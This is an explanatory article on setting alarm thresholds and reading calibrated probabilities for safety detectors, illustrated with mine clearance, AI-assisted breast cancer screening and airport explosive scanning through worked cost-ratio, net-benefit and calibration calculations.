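# Setting thresholds and communicating uncertainty when a missed detection is lethal

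## Missed detections, false alarms and three screening tasks

Safety screening means inspecting large numbers of items, nearly all of them harmless, to find the few that can kill. Deminers search soil for buried mines, trained readers search breast X-rays for early cancers, and security staff search luggage for bombs. Instruments and software do part of the searching. An automatic detector used for this works as a classifier. It converts a measurement into a score and raises an alarm if the score is at or above a chosen threshold. No threshold eliminates error, so setting one means choosing between more missed detections and more false alarms.

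A detector with one threshold has four possible outcomes, because the item in front of it is either dangerous or harmless and the detector either sounds or stays silent. A dangerous item that sets off the alarm is a detection, or hit. A dangerous item that does not set off the alarm is a miss, or false negative. A harmless item that sets off the alarm is a false alarm, or false positive. A harmless item that passes in silence is a correct clearance, which is usually the most common outcome.

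Some harmless items score as high as dangerous ones, so no threshold can separate the two groups without error. The detonator of a plastic mine, for example, may hold no more metal than a nail, and a metal detector sensitive enough to respond to the detonator will also respond to the nail. Lowering the threshold therefore increases both detections and false alarms, and raising it reduces both. For this reason, *Mine and UXO detection* (Altshuler, Andrews and Sparrow, 1997) set the rule that detections and false alarms must always be judged together when evaluating equipment that searches for mines and unexploded ordnance (UXO).

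The counts below are invented. They show the same detector inspecting the same 10,000 items, 100 of them dangerous, at two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 90 | 98 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 990 | 3,020 |
| Correct clearances | 8,910 | 6,880 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 98% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 3.1% |
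| Negative predictive value | 99.89% | 99.97% |

The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of dangerous items that the detector reports, 90 out of 100 at the higher threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it reports, here 990 out of 9,900. Medical papers usually give the complement, specificity, which would be 90 per cent. Soil is not divided into harmless items that can be counted, so trials of mine detectors measure false alarms per square metre instead.

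Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one prevents eight misses and adds 2,030 false alarms, about 254 for each miss prevented. The first 90 detections averaged only 11 false alarms each. This ratio normally rises as the threshold falls, because the last few dangerous items look most like harmless ones. Whether preventing one miss justifies 254 false alarms depends on how bad each kind of error is, and a simple formula turns that judgement into a threshold.

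Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing sets off the alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. A detector that does no better than guessing follows the diagonal between those corners. The two columns of the table are two points on one curve. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, and only better information, such as a second sensor or a longer look, raises the curve. Airports have limited time for each bag, but a committee of the US National Academies that met in 2008 and 2009 to study false alarms in airport scanners observed that, with unlimited time, the scanner's estimates of mass and density would be near-perfect.

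A common summary of how well a detector separates dangerous items from harmless ones is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is another name for the detection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. At the higher threshold d′ is therefore 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. At the lower threshold it is 2.05 + 0.51, also 2.56. The two values match because the counts were invented on the assumption that the scores of dangerous and harmless items form two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption d′ is the distance between the two peaks and doesn't depend on the threshold. Real scores fit the assumption only roughly, and where the widths differ, d′ shifts somewhat with the threshold. A d′ of zero means that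 the detector cannot tell the two groups apart.

A person who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true. The ROC curve alone cannot show this, because it also depends on the prevalence, the share of inspected items that are dangerous, which is 1 per cent in the table. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. At the higher threshold it is 90 out of 1,080, or about one in twelve. The negative predictive value is the share of "safe" results that are truly safe, here 8,910 out of 8,920. When danger is rare, this value is high for almost any detector, and even one that never sounded an alarm would score 99 per cent on the same items.

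If instead only ten items in a million are dangerous, the same detector at the same higher threshold finds nine of them and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 11,000 is true. Its detection rate is still 90 per cent and its d′ is still 2.56, but its alarms would seem far less reliable to an operator who had worked with both sets of items.

### Mines, cancers and bombs

The instruments in all three tasks detect physical properties associated with the danger, not the danger itself. A metal detector responds to metal, a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) shows changes in tissue, and an airport scanner measures how objects absorb X-rays. Most false alarms come from harmless things that share these properties.

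In humanitarian demining, the searcher is usually a deminer with a hand-held metal detector, working in protective clothing and often kneeling. The detector's coil creates a changing magnetic field, which induces currents in nearby metal, and the detector picks up those currents. Some mines contain very little metal. According to *The Detection Problem* (Evans, Temple and Nelson), the only metal may be the aluminium cup of the detonator. Some teams add ground-penetrating radar or work with dogs. After a signal, the deminer digs by hand. *Metal detector handbook for humanitarian demining* (Guelle, Smith and colleagues, 2003) explains why deminers dig up even scraps. An army that needs a route through a minefield may accept losses in return for speed, and under fire it has good reason to want fewer signals. Humanitarian teams must remove every explosive item down to a recorded depth, and no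 loss is acceptable among deminers or the people who will later use the land. Inspectors often require that cleared ground hold no metal at all, so many deminers would not call a nail a false alarm, although it is one by the definition above. Some teams do change the threshold by turning down the detector's sensitivity where they know that the local mines contain plenty of metal and can rule out other hazards.

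Mines are sparse even in mined land. Clearance teams worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a notice from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group. That is about one mine for every 1,400 square metres, though an average over whole countries is a poor guide to any particular field. Detector signals are far more frequent. Evans and colleagues cite field records from Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo, where between 2006 and 2021 teams with a combined metal and radar detector investigated 1,816,199 signals and found 56,907 mines. The positive predictive value was 3.13 per cent, or about 32 holes for each mine, even after the radar had discarded many of the metal signals.

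A missed mine may kill the deminer the same day or a farmer ten years later. At Carpiquet airfield in Normandy in 1944, dogs missed mines and the commander of their platoon lost a foot. More often the victim had no part in the search. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026); in Syria the toll rose by more than half as people returned home after the war. Most victims survive, with at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). These totals cover all such explosions, not only those from missed detections, and most of the ground may never have been searched.

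That last possibility is relevant to the harm a false alarm does. The direct effect is slow digging. A deminer looking for mines with minimal metal in sandy soil may clear 25 square metres in a day, and where scrap is too dense for a detector to be useful, the team has to excavate the entire topsoil, typically to a depth of 13 to 20 centimetres. Because clearance budgets are limited, Altshuler and colleagues concluded that time spent on false alarms leaves other ground unsearched, with its mines still in it. A threshold low enough to prevent a miss in one field can therefore leave mines in another.

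England's public health service, the NHS, invites women for breast screening every three years from about the age of 50 until they turn 71. A mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast. Two readers then judge the images independently, and arbitration settles any disagreements, as *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* describes. The equivalent of an alarm is a recall, an invitation to come back for a physical examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, in which a specialist removes a small sample of tissue. Of every 100 women screened, four need further tests and one of those four has cancer, according to the NHS guide for patients. The national counts for 2023/24 in NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) agree, with 68,664 women referred for further checks and 16,677 cancers, a positive predictive value of 24 per cent.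 The following year's rate was 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). True prevalence must be a little higher because screening misses some cancers.

It is hard to say how many cancers breast screening misses. About three in 1,000 women with a normal result develop breast cancer before their next appointment, according to Public Health England's information sheet *Breast screening*. Most of these "interval cancers" grew after the screening. Some were present but did not show on the X-ray, and the readers overlooked a small number. Only the cancers already present count as misses, and the screening service has to go back to the old images to look for them. A miss harms the woman herself, months or years later, but it is not always fatal, because many breast cancers respond to treatment even when doctors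 find them late.

A false alarm here means a second appointment, days or weeks of worry and sometimes a needle biopsy. Programmes differ in how many false alarms they accept. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives recall rates of about 10 to 12 per cent per round in the United States, while organised European programmes generally aim for about 3 to 7 per cent. The four outcomes also leave out one harm. Some of the cancers that screening correctly detects would never have hurt anyone, and since doctors cannot always tell which, some women undergo treatment they did not need.

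Since the end of 2002, US law has required explosive detection systems to scan every checked bag. At most airports the system is a computed tomography (CT) scanner, similar to those used in hospitals. It builds a three-dimensional image of the bag, and software estimates the properties of the objects inside and compares them with criteria for explosives. CT cannot detect explosives as such, the National Academies committee noted. When the software raises an alarm, a human screener studies the image and may clear the bag. If not, staff inspect it by hand in a separate room. Bags that the scanner cannot read, for instance because a solid object blocks the X-rays, go straight to that room. The committee also found that the industry uses "false alarm rate" and "probability of false alarm" interchangeably, although only the rate includes these unreadable bags, so a published figure may refer to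 either measure.

Carry-on bags almost never contain a bomb. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found 6,678 firearms among 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2024, about one for every 300,000 bags, and bombs are far rarer than guns. Practically every explosives alarm is therefore false, however good the scanner. Yet a single missed bomb can kill the hundreds of people on an airliner within hours. The screener who cleared the bag is not in danger from the miss, unlike a deminer, who kneels on the ground he has just searched.

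The committee reported a TSA estimate that each percentage point of the false alarm rate costs the government millions of dollars a year. At the 2024 volume of 494 million checked bags, one percentage point is almost five million bags. Most of the money pays for staff time, and the rest for secure rooms and the machinery that takes a bag out of the flow and returns it to the right flight. At passenger checkpoints, and in metro systems that X-ray bags at the station entrance, the owner waits for the bag, so false alarms also cause queues. As in demining, false alarms can lead to misses elsewhere by occupying people who might have caught another threat. Scanners at the time looked only for certain explosives, and the committee expected that fewer false alarms would make room for work on detecting more.

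In each task a person decides how to respond to the machine's alarms, and that person adapts to how the machine performs. A screener who has opened thousands of harmless bags may search the next one carelessly. A reader whose machine is usually right may stop looking where it raises no alarm, which is a form of automation bias. The best threshold for the machine alone may therefore be wrong for the machine and its operator together. Anyone who deploys such a detector has to decide where to set the threshold and what to tell the operator about how far to trust an alarm or the absence of one.

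## Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors

In the invented counts above, the lower threshold adds 254 false alarms for each miss it prevents. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks one miss is worse than 254 false alarms. Making the same comparison for a single item gives a rule for the best threshold.

Suppose that an item has probability p of being dangerous. If the detector sounds, the only possible error is a false alarm, with probability 1 − p and cost C_FP. If the detector stays silent, the only possible error is a miss, with probability p and cost C_FN. Sounding is at least as good on average when

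(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and dividing top and bottom by C_FP gives

p ≥ 1 / (1 + r)

Here r is the cost ratio, C_FN / C_FP, which is the number of false alarms that together are as bad as one miss. If the two errors are equally bad, the detector should sound at a probability of one half. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, it should sound at 1 in 1,001. The rule uses only the ratio, so nobody has to value a life in money.

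Each cost is the difference in value between two outcomes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by assigning a value to all four possible outcomes. The cost of a missed cancer is how much worse off the woman is than if screening had found it. She is much worse off if the tumour was fast-growing and surgeons could have removed it, but no worse off if it would never have troubled her. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the items rated at 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 1,000 is actually dangerous.

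Many detectors produce a score that is not a probability, and for them the rule takes another form. The likelihood ratio (LR) of a score compares how often dangerous and harmless items produce it. A score with an LR of 10 is ten times as common among dangerous items, and one with an LR of 0.1 is ten times as common among harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item is dangerous after the measurement equal the odds before it multiplied by the LR. The odds before it are π/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, and a probability of 1/(1 + r) is the same as odds of 1 to r. The detector should therefore sound when

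LR ≥ (1/r) × (1 − π)/π

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026), a paper on blood tests, derives the same formula by minimizing the average cost of a threshold over all patients. Raising the threshold slightly removes some false alarms and adds some misses, and at the minimum the resulting changes in cost cancel. The proof that this gives a single best threshold assumes that the LR rises steadily with the score. That assumption can fail, for example when a very strong signal is more typical of a buried car part than of a mine, and then no single cutoff is the best rule.

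The Youden index, a popular shortcut, sets the threshold where the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by the most, which is where the LR is 1. De Paula and colleagues object that this assumes equal costs and equal numbers of sick and healthy people. More exactly, it assumes a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π, whatever the actual costs are. That ratio is 199 when 5 items in 1,000 are dangerous and about ten million when one in ten million is. De Paula and colleagues estimated from Covid-19 antibody data that the cost-based cutoff reduced the average cost of errors by up to 63 per cent where the two costs differed.

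### The same cost ratio in a clinic and at an airport

With a cost ratio of 1,000 and a population in which 5 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, the required LR is (1/1,000) × 995/5, or about 0.2. At an airport where one bag in ten million contains a bomb, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same cost ratio gives a required LR of about 10,000.

Before anyone looks at her X-ray, each woman's probability of cancer is already five times the level at which an alarm is worthwhile. She should therefore be recalled unless her X-ray gets a score that is more than five times as common among healthy women as among women with cancer. The bag's probability of containing a bomb starts at one ten-thousandth of the alarm level, so the bag should pass unless it gets a score that is at least ten thousand times as common among bags with bombs as among ordinary luggage.

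These policies differ greatly when applied to the invented detector of the previous section, which has a d′ of 2.56. With the threshold the rule sets for the clinic, the detector would find 97 per cent of the cancers and recall 26 per cent of the healthy women. With the one it sets for the airport, the detector would find about 1 per cent of the bombs and stop roughly one harmless bag in 1.8 million.

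No airport would run a scanner like that, but the problem is the cost ratio rather than the rule. If a false alarm costs $10 in staff time and delay, a ratio of 1,000 puts the cost of losing an airliner at $10,000. Running the same detector at a 90 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false alarm rate implies a ratio of about ten million, or $100 million for a missed bomb, which few people would call excessive for an aircraft full of passengers. The prevalence of bombs at an airport is also not fixed, because attackers who learned that scanners missed 99 bombs in 100 would presumably send more.

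The formula must use the prevalence where the detector will operate. Developers often train medical software on samples in which disease is far more common than in a clinic, and Flores and colleagues describe how to correct its output with Bayes' theorem. A score of 50 per cent from software trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people becomes 0.5 per cent where 5 people in 1,000 are sick. The corrected score is still high enough for an alarm at a cost ratio of 1,000 but not at 100, where the uncorrected score would easily have triggered one.

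### "A miss is lethal, so flag everything"

People who operate safety detectors sometimes reject this sort of calculation. They argue, roughly, that a miss can kill while a false alarm wastes only time and money, so no number of false alarms is as bad as a death. Since flagging more items prevents more misses, they conclude that the detector should flag everything that could conceivably be dangerous.

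The cost of a miss in the formula is an average over all its possible outcomes, including death and the injuries and late-found cancers that people survive. This makes the cost ratio lower than it would be if every miss were fatal, but not small.

The claim that no number of false alarms is as bad as a death makes the cost ratio infinite. The probability needed to trigger an alarm then falls to zero, so every item is flagged and the detector is useless because its readings no longer affect any decision. Someone must then clear the flagged items by hand search, biopsy or excavation, and those methods also miss things. If any chance of a miss were intolerable, nobody could accept their results and no bag could be cleared to fly, so anyone who boards an aircraft accepts some finite ratio.

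False alarms can harm people, and the argument is weakest where it assumes that they waste only time and money. A deminer digging up a nail may be kneeling beside ground he has not yet searched, and after thirty harmless scraps he may dig carelessly at the mine. Digging up scrap also delays the clearance of other land. In breast screening, the harm includes needless biopsies and treatment. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* puts the annual cost of false-positive mammograms and overdiagnosis among American women aged 40 to 59 at $4 billion. The National Academies committee on airport scanners cited research suggesting that a high false alarm rate may make screeners less likely to recognise a real threat, because they come to expect harmless causes.

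So even someone who cares only about deaths has a finite cost ratio. If one missed mine in five eventually kills someone, and one needless excavation in 100,000 directly or indirectly does the same, the ratio is 20,000. Both probabilities are invented, and the one for excavations would be hard to measure. But it isn't zero, so a missed mine can't be treated as infinitely more costly than a needless excavation.

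The remaining assumption is that flagging more items prevents more misses. This holds only if inspectors examine each flagged item as carefully as before, which they may not do if their time is limited.

A weaker version of the argument holds. A miss may well be as bad as many thousands of false alarms, and flagging everything is the best policy where danger is common enough and the detector poor enough. Demining teams do this when they dig up all the topsoil on land littered with scrap.

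### Whose costs, and on what scale

The formula adds up costs as if one person bore them all. This is nearly true in breast screening, where every woman who attends runs some risk of each error and can ask herself how many needless recalls she would accept for earlier treatment of a cancer. Women may answer differently, and Flores and colleagues want a threshold that can be adjusted to such preferences instead of a fixed standard. In demining, careful clearance protects one village while another waits. At an airport, a miss would kill passengers, the government pays for false alarms, and the screener risks blame for a miss but seldom for a delay. Given the same test report, a manager whose bonus depended on queue lengths might want a higher threshold than one who would have to testify after a bombing.

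Even the most obvious of these costs can be hard to determine. The TSA prioritised a high detection rate and accepted the false alarms, but the National Academies committee found that it did not comprehensively collect or analyse data on them. The committee could not establish how the false alarm rate affected staffing or costs, which means the agency had chosen a cost ratio without knowing one of the two costs.

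A deeper objection is that lives and delays do not belong on one scale. *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer* describes how this objection arose in response to a system that filtered out negative three-dimensional mammograms. The system could have cut radiologists' workload by almost 40 per cent and recalls by 25 per cent, with a detection rate that met the statistical test for being no worse than theirs. It missed four of 459 cancers that the radiologists had found. In an accompanying editorial, Philpotts suggested that women would not find such misses acceptable. On this view, avoiding recalls cannot make up for missing the four cancers.

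The usual reply is that every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if nobody has stated it. An operator who sounds the alarm only at a probability of 1 in 201 or higher behaves as if a miss were as bad as 200 false alarms. Human readers have thresholds too. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German screening centres recalled 41.9 women per 1,000 and found 6.2 cancers, or about six false alarms per cancer. In AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, a US practice recalled 123 per 1,000 and found 6.7 cancers, or about 17 false alarms per cancer. Differences in skill or equipment may explain part of the gap. These averages also understate the implied cost ratios, which depend on the woman least likely to have cancer whom each service would still recall.

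Sometimes a contest or a piece of software sets the ratio of the two costs without anyone discussing it. In 2023, more than 1,500 teams entered a Radiological Society of North America competition for algorithms that detect breast cancer. They tuned their algorithms for predictive value and specificity, and the median entry recalled only 1.7 per cent of women and found 27.6 per cent of the cancers (RSNA, 2025). The low detection rate reflects where the teams set their thresholds as well as how well their algorithms could distinguish cancer from healthy tissue.

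The reply shows that a ratio can be inferred from the operator's behaviour, but not that the operator accepts it as a value judgement. A doctor who thinks lives and delays are incomparable may regard the ratio as a by-product of a duty, for instance to keep the miss rate below a fixed maximum. A better reply doesn't require a common scale for lives and delays. Suppose one demining team digs 100 extra holes for each additional mine it finds, while another digs 10,000. If the second team gives up one mine and its 10,000 holes go to the first, the first can find up to 100 more mines with the same amount of digging. Unequal ratios therefore lead to more deaths, which matters even to someone who refuses to compare lives with anything else. Unequal ratios can still be defended as fair, because the people living on the second team's land may claim the same standard of clearance as everyone else,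 but anyone who defends them this way has to accept the additional deaths.

### One mammography system at two thresholds

A study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) provides real numbers for the calculation. *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) reports that Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and colleagues ran a commercial AI system over 26,693 digital mammography examinations from 2010 to 2019 and searched a state cancer registry for diagnoses within a year of each. *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* (AuntMinnie) reports that the system rated 58.2 per cent of the examinations as low risk, 27.7 per cent as intermediate and 14.0 per cent as elevated. An intermediate rating can count as an alarm or not, so the system has two possible thresholds. Radiologists had read the same images without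 AI.

| | Radiologists | AI, elevated only | AI, intermediate and elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | 58.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Hall (2025) reported in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the system produced 3,625 false alarms among the elevated ratings and 7,365 among the intermediate ones. Together with the percentages, these counts imply about 166 cancers, or 6.2 per 1,000 examinations. At the higher threshold, the system finds about 124 of them, with 29 false alarms for each. At the lower threshold, it finds about 33 more and adds about 7,400 recalls, roughly 225 for each extra cancer. In the study's 4,824 examinations with three-dimensional mammography, where the percentages fit a total of 37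 cancers, the system found four more cancers at the lower threshold and added 955 recalls, about 240 for each extra cancer.

Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than about 225 needless recalls should therefore count intermediate ratings as alarms, if the only choices are to raise an alarm or not. An intermediate rating is weak evidence that a woman is healthy. About 4.4 in 1,000 women with this rating had cancer, against 6.2 in 1,000 overall, so the rating makes cancer slightly less likely. Recalling these women is still the right decision for anyone who weighs the errors this way because, as explained earlier, the prevalence is already above their alarm level and the rating doesn't lower the probability of cancer enough to bring it below that level.

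The negative predictive value barely reflects how many cancers a system misses. At the higher threshold, the system misses about 42 of 166 cancers, or a quarter, yet 99.8 per cent of its "safe" results are correct because it gave that result to about 22,900 women. A system that called every examination safe would detect no cancers and still have a negative predictive value of 99.4 per cent. A buyer who wants to know how many cancers a system will overlook should ask for its detection rate.

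Chen and colleagues concluded that radiologists could probably trust a low-risk rating in an annual screening programme, partly because the cancers that the AI missed were commonly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. About one woman in 1,550 had cancer in the low-risk group, which falls below the lower threshold. The annual interval matters because in England, where three years pass between appointments, the same missed tumour would have three times as long to grow and the miss would do more harm.

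The detection rates themselves may be unreliable, because the researchers compared ratings with diagnoses for whole examinations and did not check whether the AI had marked the right place. A companion paper, *External validation of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm on a diverse population* (2025), did check this for cancers that radiologists had overlooked. It covered almost the same set of digital mammograms and found 13 such cancers. All 13 had intermediate or elevated ratings, but the system had marked the tumour itself in only seven. The system flags more than 40 per cent of all examinations, so it would have flagged about five of the 13 by chance.

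The detection rate also depends on which cancers the researchers count. In Norway, an AI system gave its highest score to 87.6 per cent of the cancers found at screening but only 44.9 per cent of those that appeared between screenings, according to *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations*. An evaluation that leaves out cancers that appear between screenings makes any threshold look safer than it is.

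Chen and colleagues worried that radiologists might feel compelled to recall every woman with an intermediate rating, but radiologists at the US practice mentioned above did not. After the practice introduced AI, the software rated 34.9 per cent of examinations as intermediate and 3.8 per cent as elevated, yet the recall rate rose only from 12.3 to 12.8 per cent, AuntMinnie reported. If the radiologists had recalled every woman with an intermediate rating, the recall rate would have roughly tripled. Neither the rise in recalls nor the small rise in cancers detected was statistically significant.

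### Net benefit

Comparing two thresholds at a time becomes awkward when there are several options and people disagree about the cost ratio. Decision-curve analysis, which the statistician Andrew Vickers and colleagues developed for medical tests, deals with both difficulties. It scores each policy by its net benefit:

net benefit = (detections − false alarms / r) / number of items

Each detection counts as one, and each false alarm subtracts the fraction of a detection that the cost ratio says it is worth. Never sounding an alarm has a net benefit of zero. Sounding it for every item has a net benefit of π − (1 − π)/r, and a detector has to beat both of these policies to be worth using. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each policy over a range of cost ratios, so that readers can look up the ratio they believe in. (Flores and colleagues use a variant that rewards correct clearances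 instead of penalising false alarms, which ranks the policies in the same order.)

The following values, per 1,000 women, come from applying the formula to the UCLA figures for digital mammography.

| Policy | r = 100 | r = 500 | r = 1,300 | r = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 4.84 | 5.38 | 5.46 | 5.50 |
| AI, elevated only | 3.27 | 4.36 | 4.52 | 4.60 |
| AI, intermediate and elevated | 1.73 | 5.02 | 5.53 | 5.76 |
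| Recall every woman | −3.72 | 4.23 | 5.45 | 6.02 |

The AI at its higher threshold is never the best choice, because the radiologists found more cancers with half the recalls. At its lower threshold, the AI found about nine more cancers than the radiologists but made about 9,200 more recalls, or roughly 1,000 per extra cancer, so it is better than them only above a cost ratio of about 1,000. Above about 1,550, recalling every woman without reading the mammograms is better still, so the AI is the best of the four policies only in the narrow range between. Each end of that range depends on nine or ten cancers, so a few more or fewer would move it by hundreds.

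These comparisons assume that the examinations after a recall find every cancer and that the cost per recall does not rise with the number of recalls. They also assess AI as a replacement for radiologists, whereas most clinics would use it as an aid. Still, the table shows that anyone who seriously held a cost ratio of 5,000 in breast screening would have to favour further tests for all women, which no programme in this section comes close to offering.

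Decision curves often cross, as they do here, and then the method does not show which option is best overall. Vickers and colleagues have avoided reducing a curve to a single number. Flores and colleagues think this is a limitation, because a hospital may not know exactly how common a disease will be among its future patients. They propose averaging performance over a limited range of plausible prevalences. The average gives a definite ranking, but the ranking depends on the range someone chooses.

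### When inspectors can check only so many alarms

Many organisations set the threshold by how many alarms their staff can handle, without ever discussing cost ratios. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) works out the best way to do this. If a clinic can follow up at most a certain share of patients, it should rank them by likelihood ratio and flag from the top until it has used its capacity. Flagging no other group of the same size would find more disease, because these are the patients most likely to be ill.

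Fraiman and Fraiman prove that the resulting rule is the same as one that minimises errors under a prevalence different from the true one. Keeping the true prevalence and changing the cost ratio gives the same rule. A capacity limit is therefore another way of choosing a cost ratio, and whoever sets the budget makes that choice. If a hospital has staff to recall only the 14 per cent of women with elevated ratings, it acts as if a missed cancer were less bad than about 225 needless recalls. The limit may be sound if the money could save more lives elsewhere in the hospital. But the radiologists did not choose the ratio, and adjusting the software more carefully cannot change it.

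Exceeding capacity can be worse than setting a high threshold. Fraiman and Fraiman assume that staff who face too many alarms examine a random selection, in which case

effective detection rate = detection rate × (capacity / share of items flagged)

Suppose the hospital with capacity to examine 14 per cent of women uses the lower threshold and flags 41.8 per cent. It can examine only a third of the women it flags. If it chooses them at random, its effective detection rate falls from 94.0 per cent to about 31 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent at the higher threshold. A sensible hospital would call in the women with elevated ratings first, but its staff can do that only if they see the rating as well as the alarm.

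The harm done by a high threshold depends on what happens to the items that the detector does not flag. Some American clinics would like to read a mammogram while the woman is still in the building, so that she can have any further tests on the same visit. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow Up* explains that they do not have enough staff to do this for everyone. Diana Miglioretti and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tried two AI systems on 3,468 consecutive examinations. Flagging 2 per cent of them, about 70 women, picked out half of the cancers that screening detected, according to AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*. A radiologist still reads every remaining mammogram in the normal way, so a miss usually means a wait of some days, and a high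 threshold makes sense. A detector that overlooked half the cancers would be indefensible if the women it did not flag were sent home for a year.

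## When a classifier's score can be read as a probability

The cost-based threshold needs a probability, but many detectors display a score that only looks like a probability. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns trainees that a score of 87 from mammography software does not mean an 87 per cent chance of cancer.

Transpara, a commercial mammography system, rates each examination from 1 to 10. Its developer set the scale so that about a tenth of normal examinations fall into each category, according to *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*. A 10 means the examination looks more suspicious than about 90 per cent of normal ones. The score is a rank, so it would be the same whether one woman in ten or one in a thousand had cancer. Lunit's software gives scores from 0 to 100. *Reader bias in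 breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a threshold of 40 because the software had matched the average radiologist's specificity at that score, not because anyone had shown that 40 per cent of women with that score had cancer.

Mistaking a score for a probability can affect treatment decisions. Doctors consider a biopsy when the probability of cancer reaches about 2 per cent. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* raised the radiologists' rating by one step whenever Lunit's score exceeded 2 per cent, as if the score were a probability of cancer. The software reported any score below 10 per cent as negative.

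A classifier is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

P(dangerous | stated probability = p) = p

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the ability to give dangerous items higher scores than harmless ones. The ROC curve and d′ measure discrimination. Dividing every calibrated probability by ten would make the stated risks ten times too low but leave the order of the items, and therefore the ROC curve, unchanged. Conversely, Flores and colleagues point out that software that gave every woman the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to recall.

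### A good average can hide a bad threshold

The usual check on calibration is a reliability diagram. The tester sorts items into groups by stated probability and plots one point for each group, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that proved dangerous on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the classifier understated the risk. On axes that run from 0 to 100 per cent, even a tenfold error near a threshold of 0.1 per cent is too small to see.

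Many papers reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each group:

ECE = Σ (items in group / all items) × |observed share − average stated probability|

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) divides stated risks into ten groups of equal width, a common choice, so every risk below 10 per cent falls into the same group. The invented counts below show what can go wrong.

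| | Items | Stated risk | Dangerous items predicted | Dangerous items present | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score band | 60,000 | 0.05% | 30 | 300 | 0.5% |
| Upper score band | 40,000 | 2.675% | 1,070 | 800 | 2.0% |
| All | 100,000 | 1.1% | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1.1% |

Both bands belong to the first of the ten groups. The software predicted 1,100 dangerous items in that group and the group contained 1,100, so the ECE is zero.

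Suppose a miss is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, which puts the threshold at 0.1 per cent. The lower band's predicted risk is half of that, so the detector does not flag these items, and 300 dangerous ones pass instead of the predicted 30. The band's true risk is five times the threshold. Flagging the whole band would produce about 200 false alarms for each dangerous item found, well below the 1,000 that would be as bad as a miss.

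Giving each band its own group would raise the ECE only to 0.54 percentage points, about a tenth of the average that Liu measured for ordinary models. *TCE* (2023) objects to this kind of measure because when danger is rare, a small ECE may reflect only the rarity. For example, software that rated all 100,000 items at zero risk would have an ECE of 1.1 points. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) suggests giving more weight to the ends of the scale, since confusing a risk of 1 in 100 with 1 in 1,000 may matter far more than a slight error around 30 per cent.

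*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably estimate the ECE from data for every classifier with continuous output. It proposes instead the cutoff calibration error, which is the largest difference, over all intervals of stated probabilities, between the number of dangerous items predicted and the number present, divided by the number of all items. In the example, the lower band alone gives 270 in 100,000, or 0.27 percentage points. If this error is small, no other threshold on the same score would give much better decisions. However, the error must be small compared with the prevalence, because the guarantee limits the avoidable loss only to twice the error. Here that allows a loss equivalent to about 540 misses when only 1,100 dangerous items exist.

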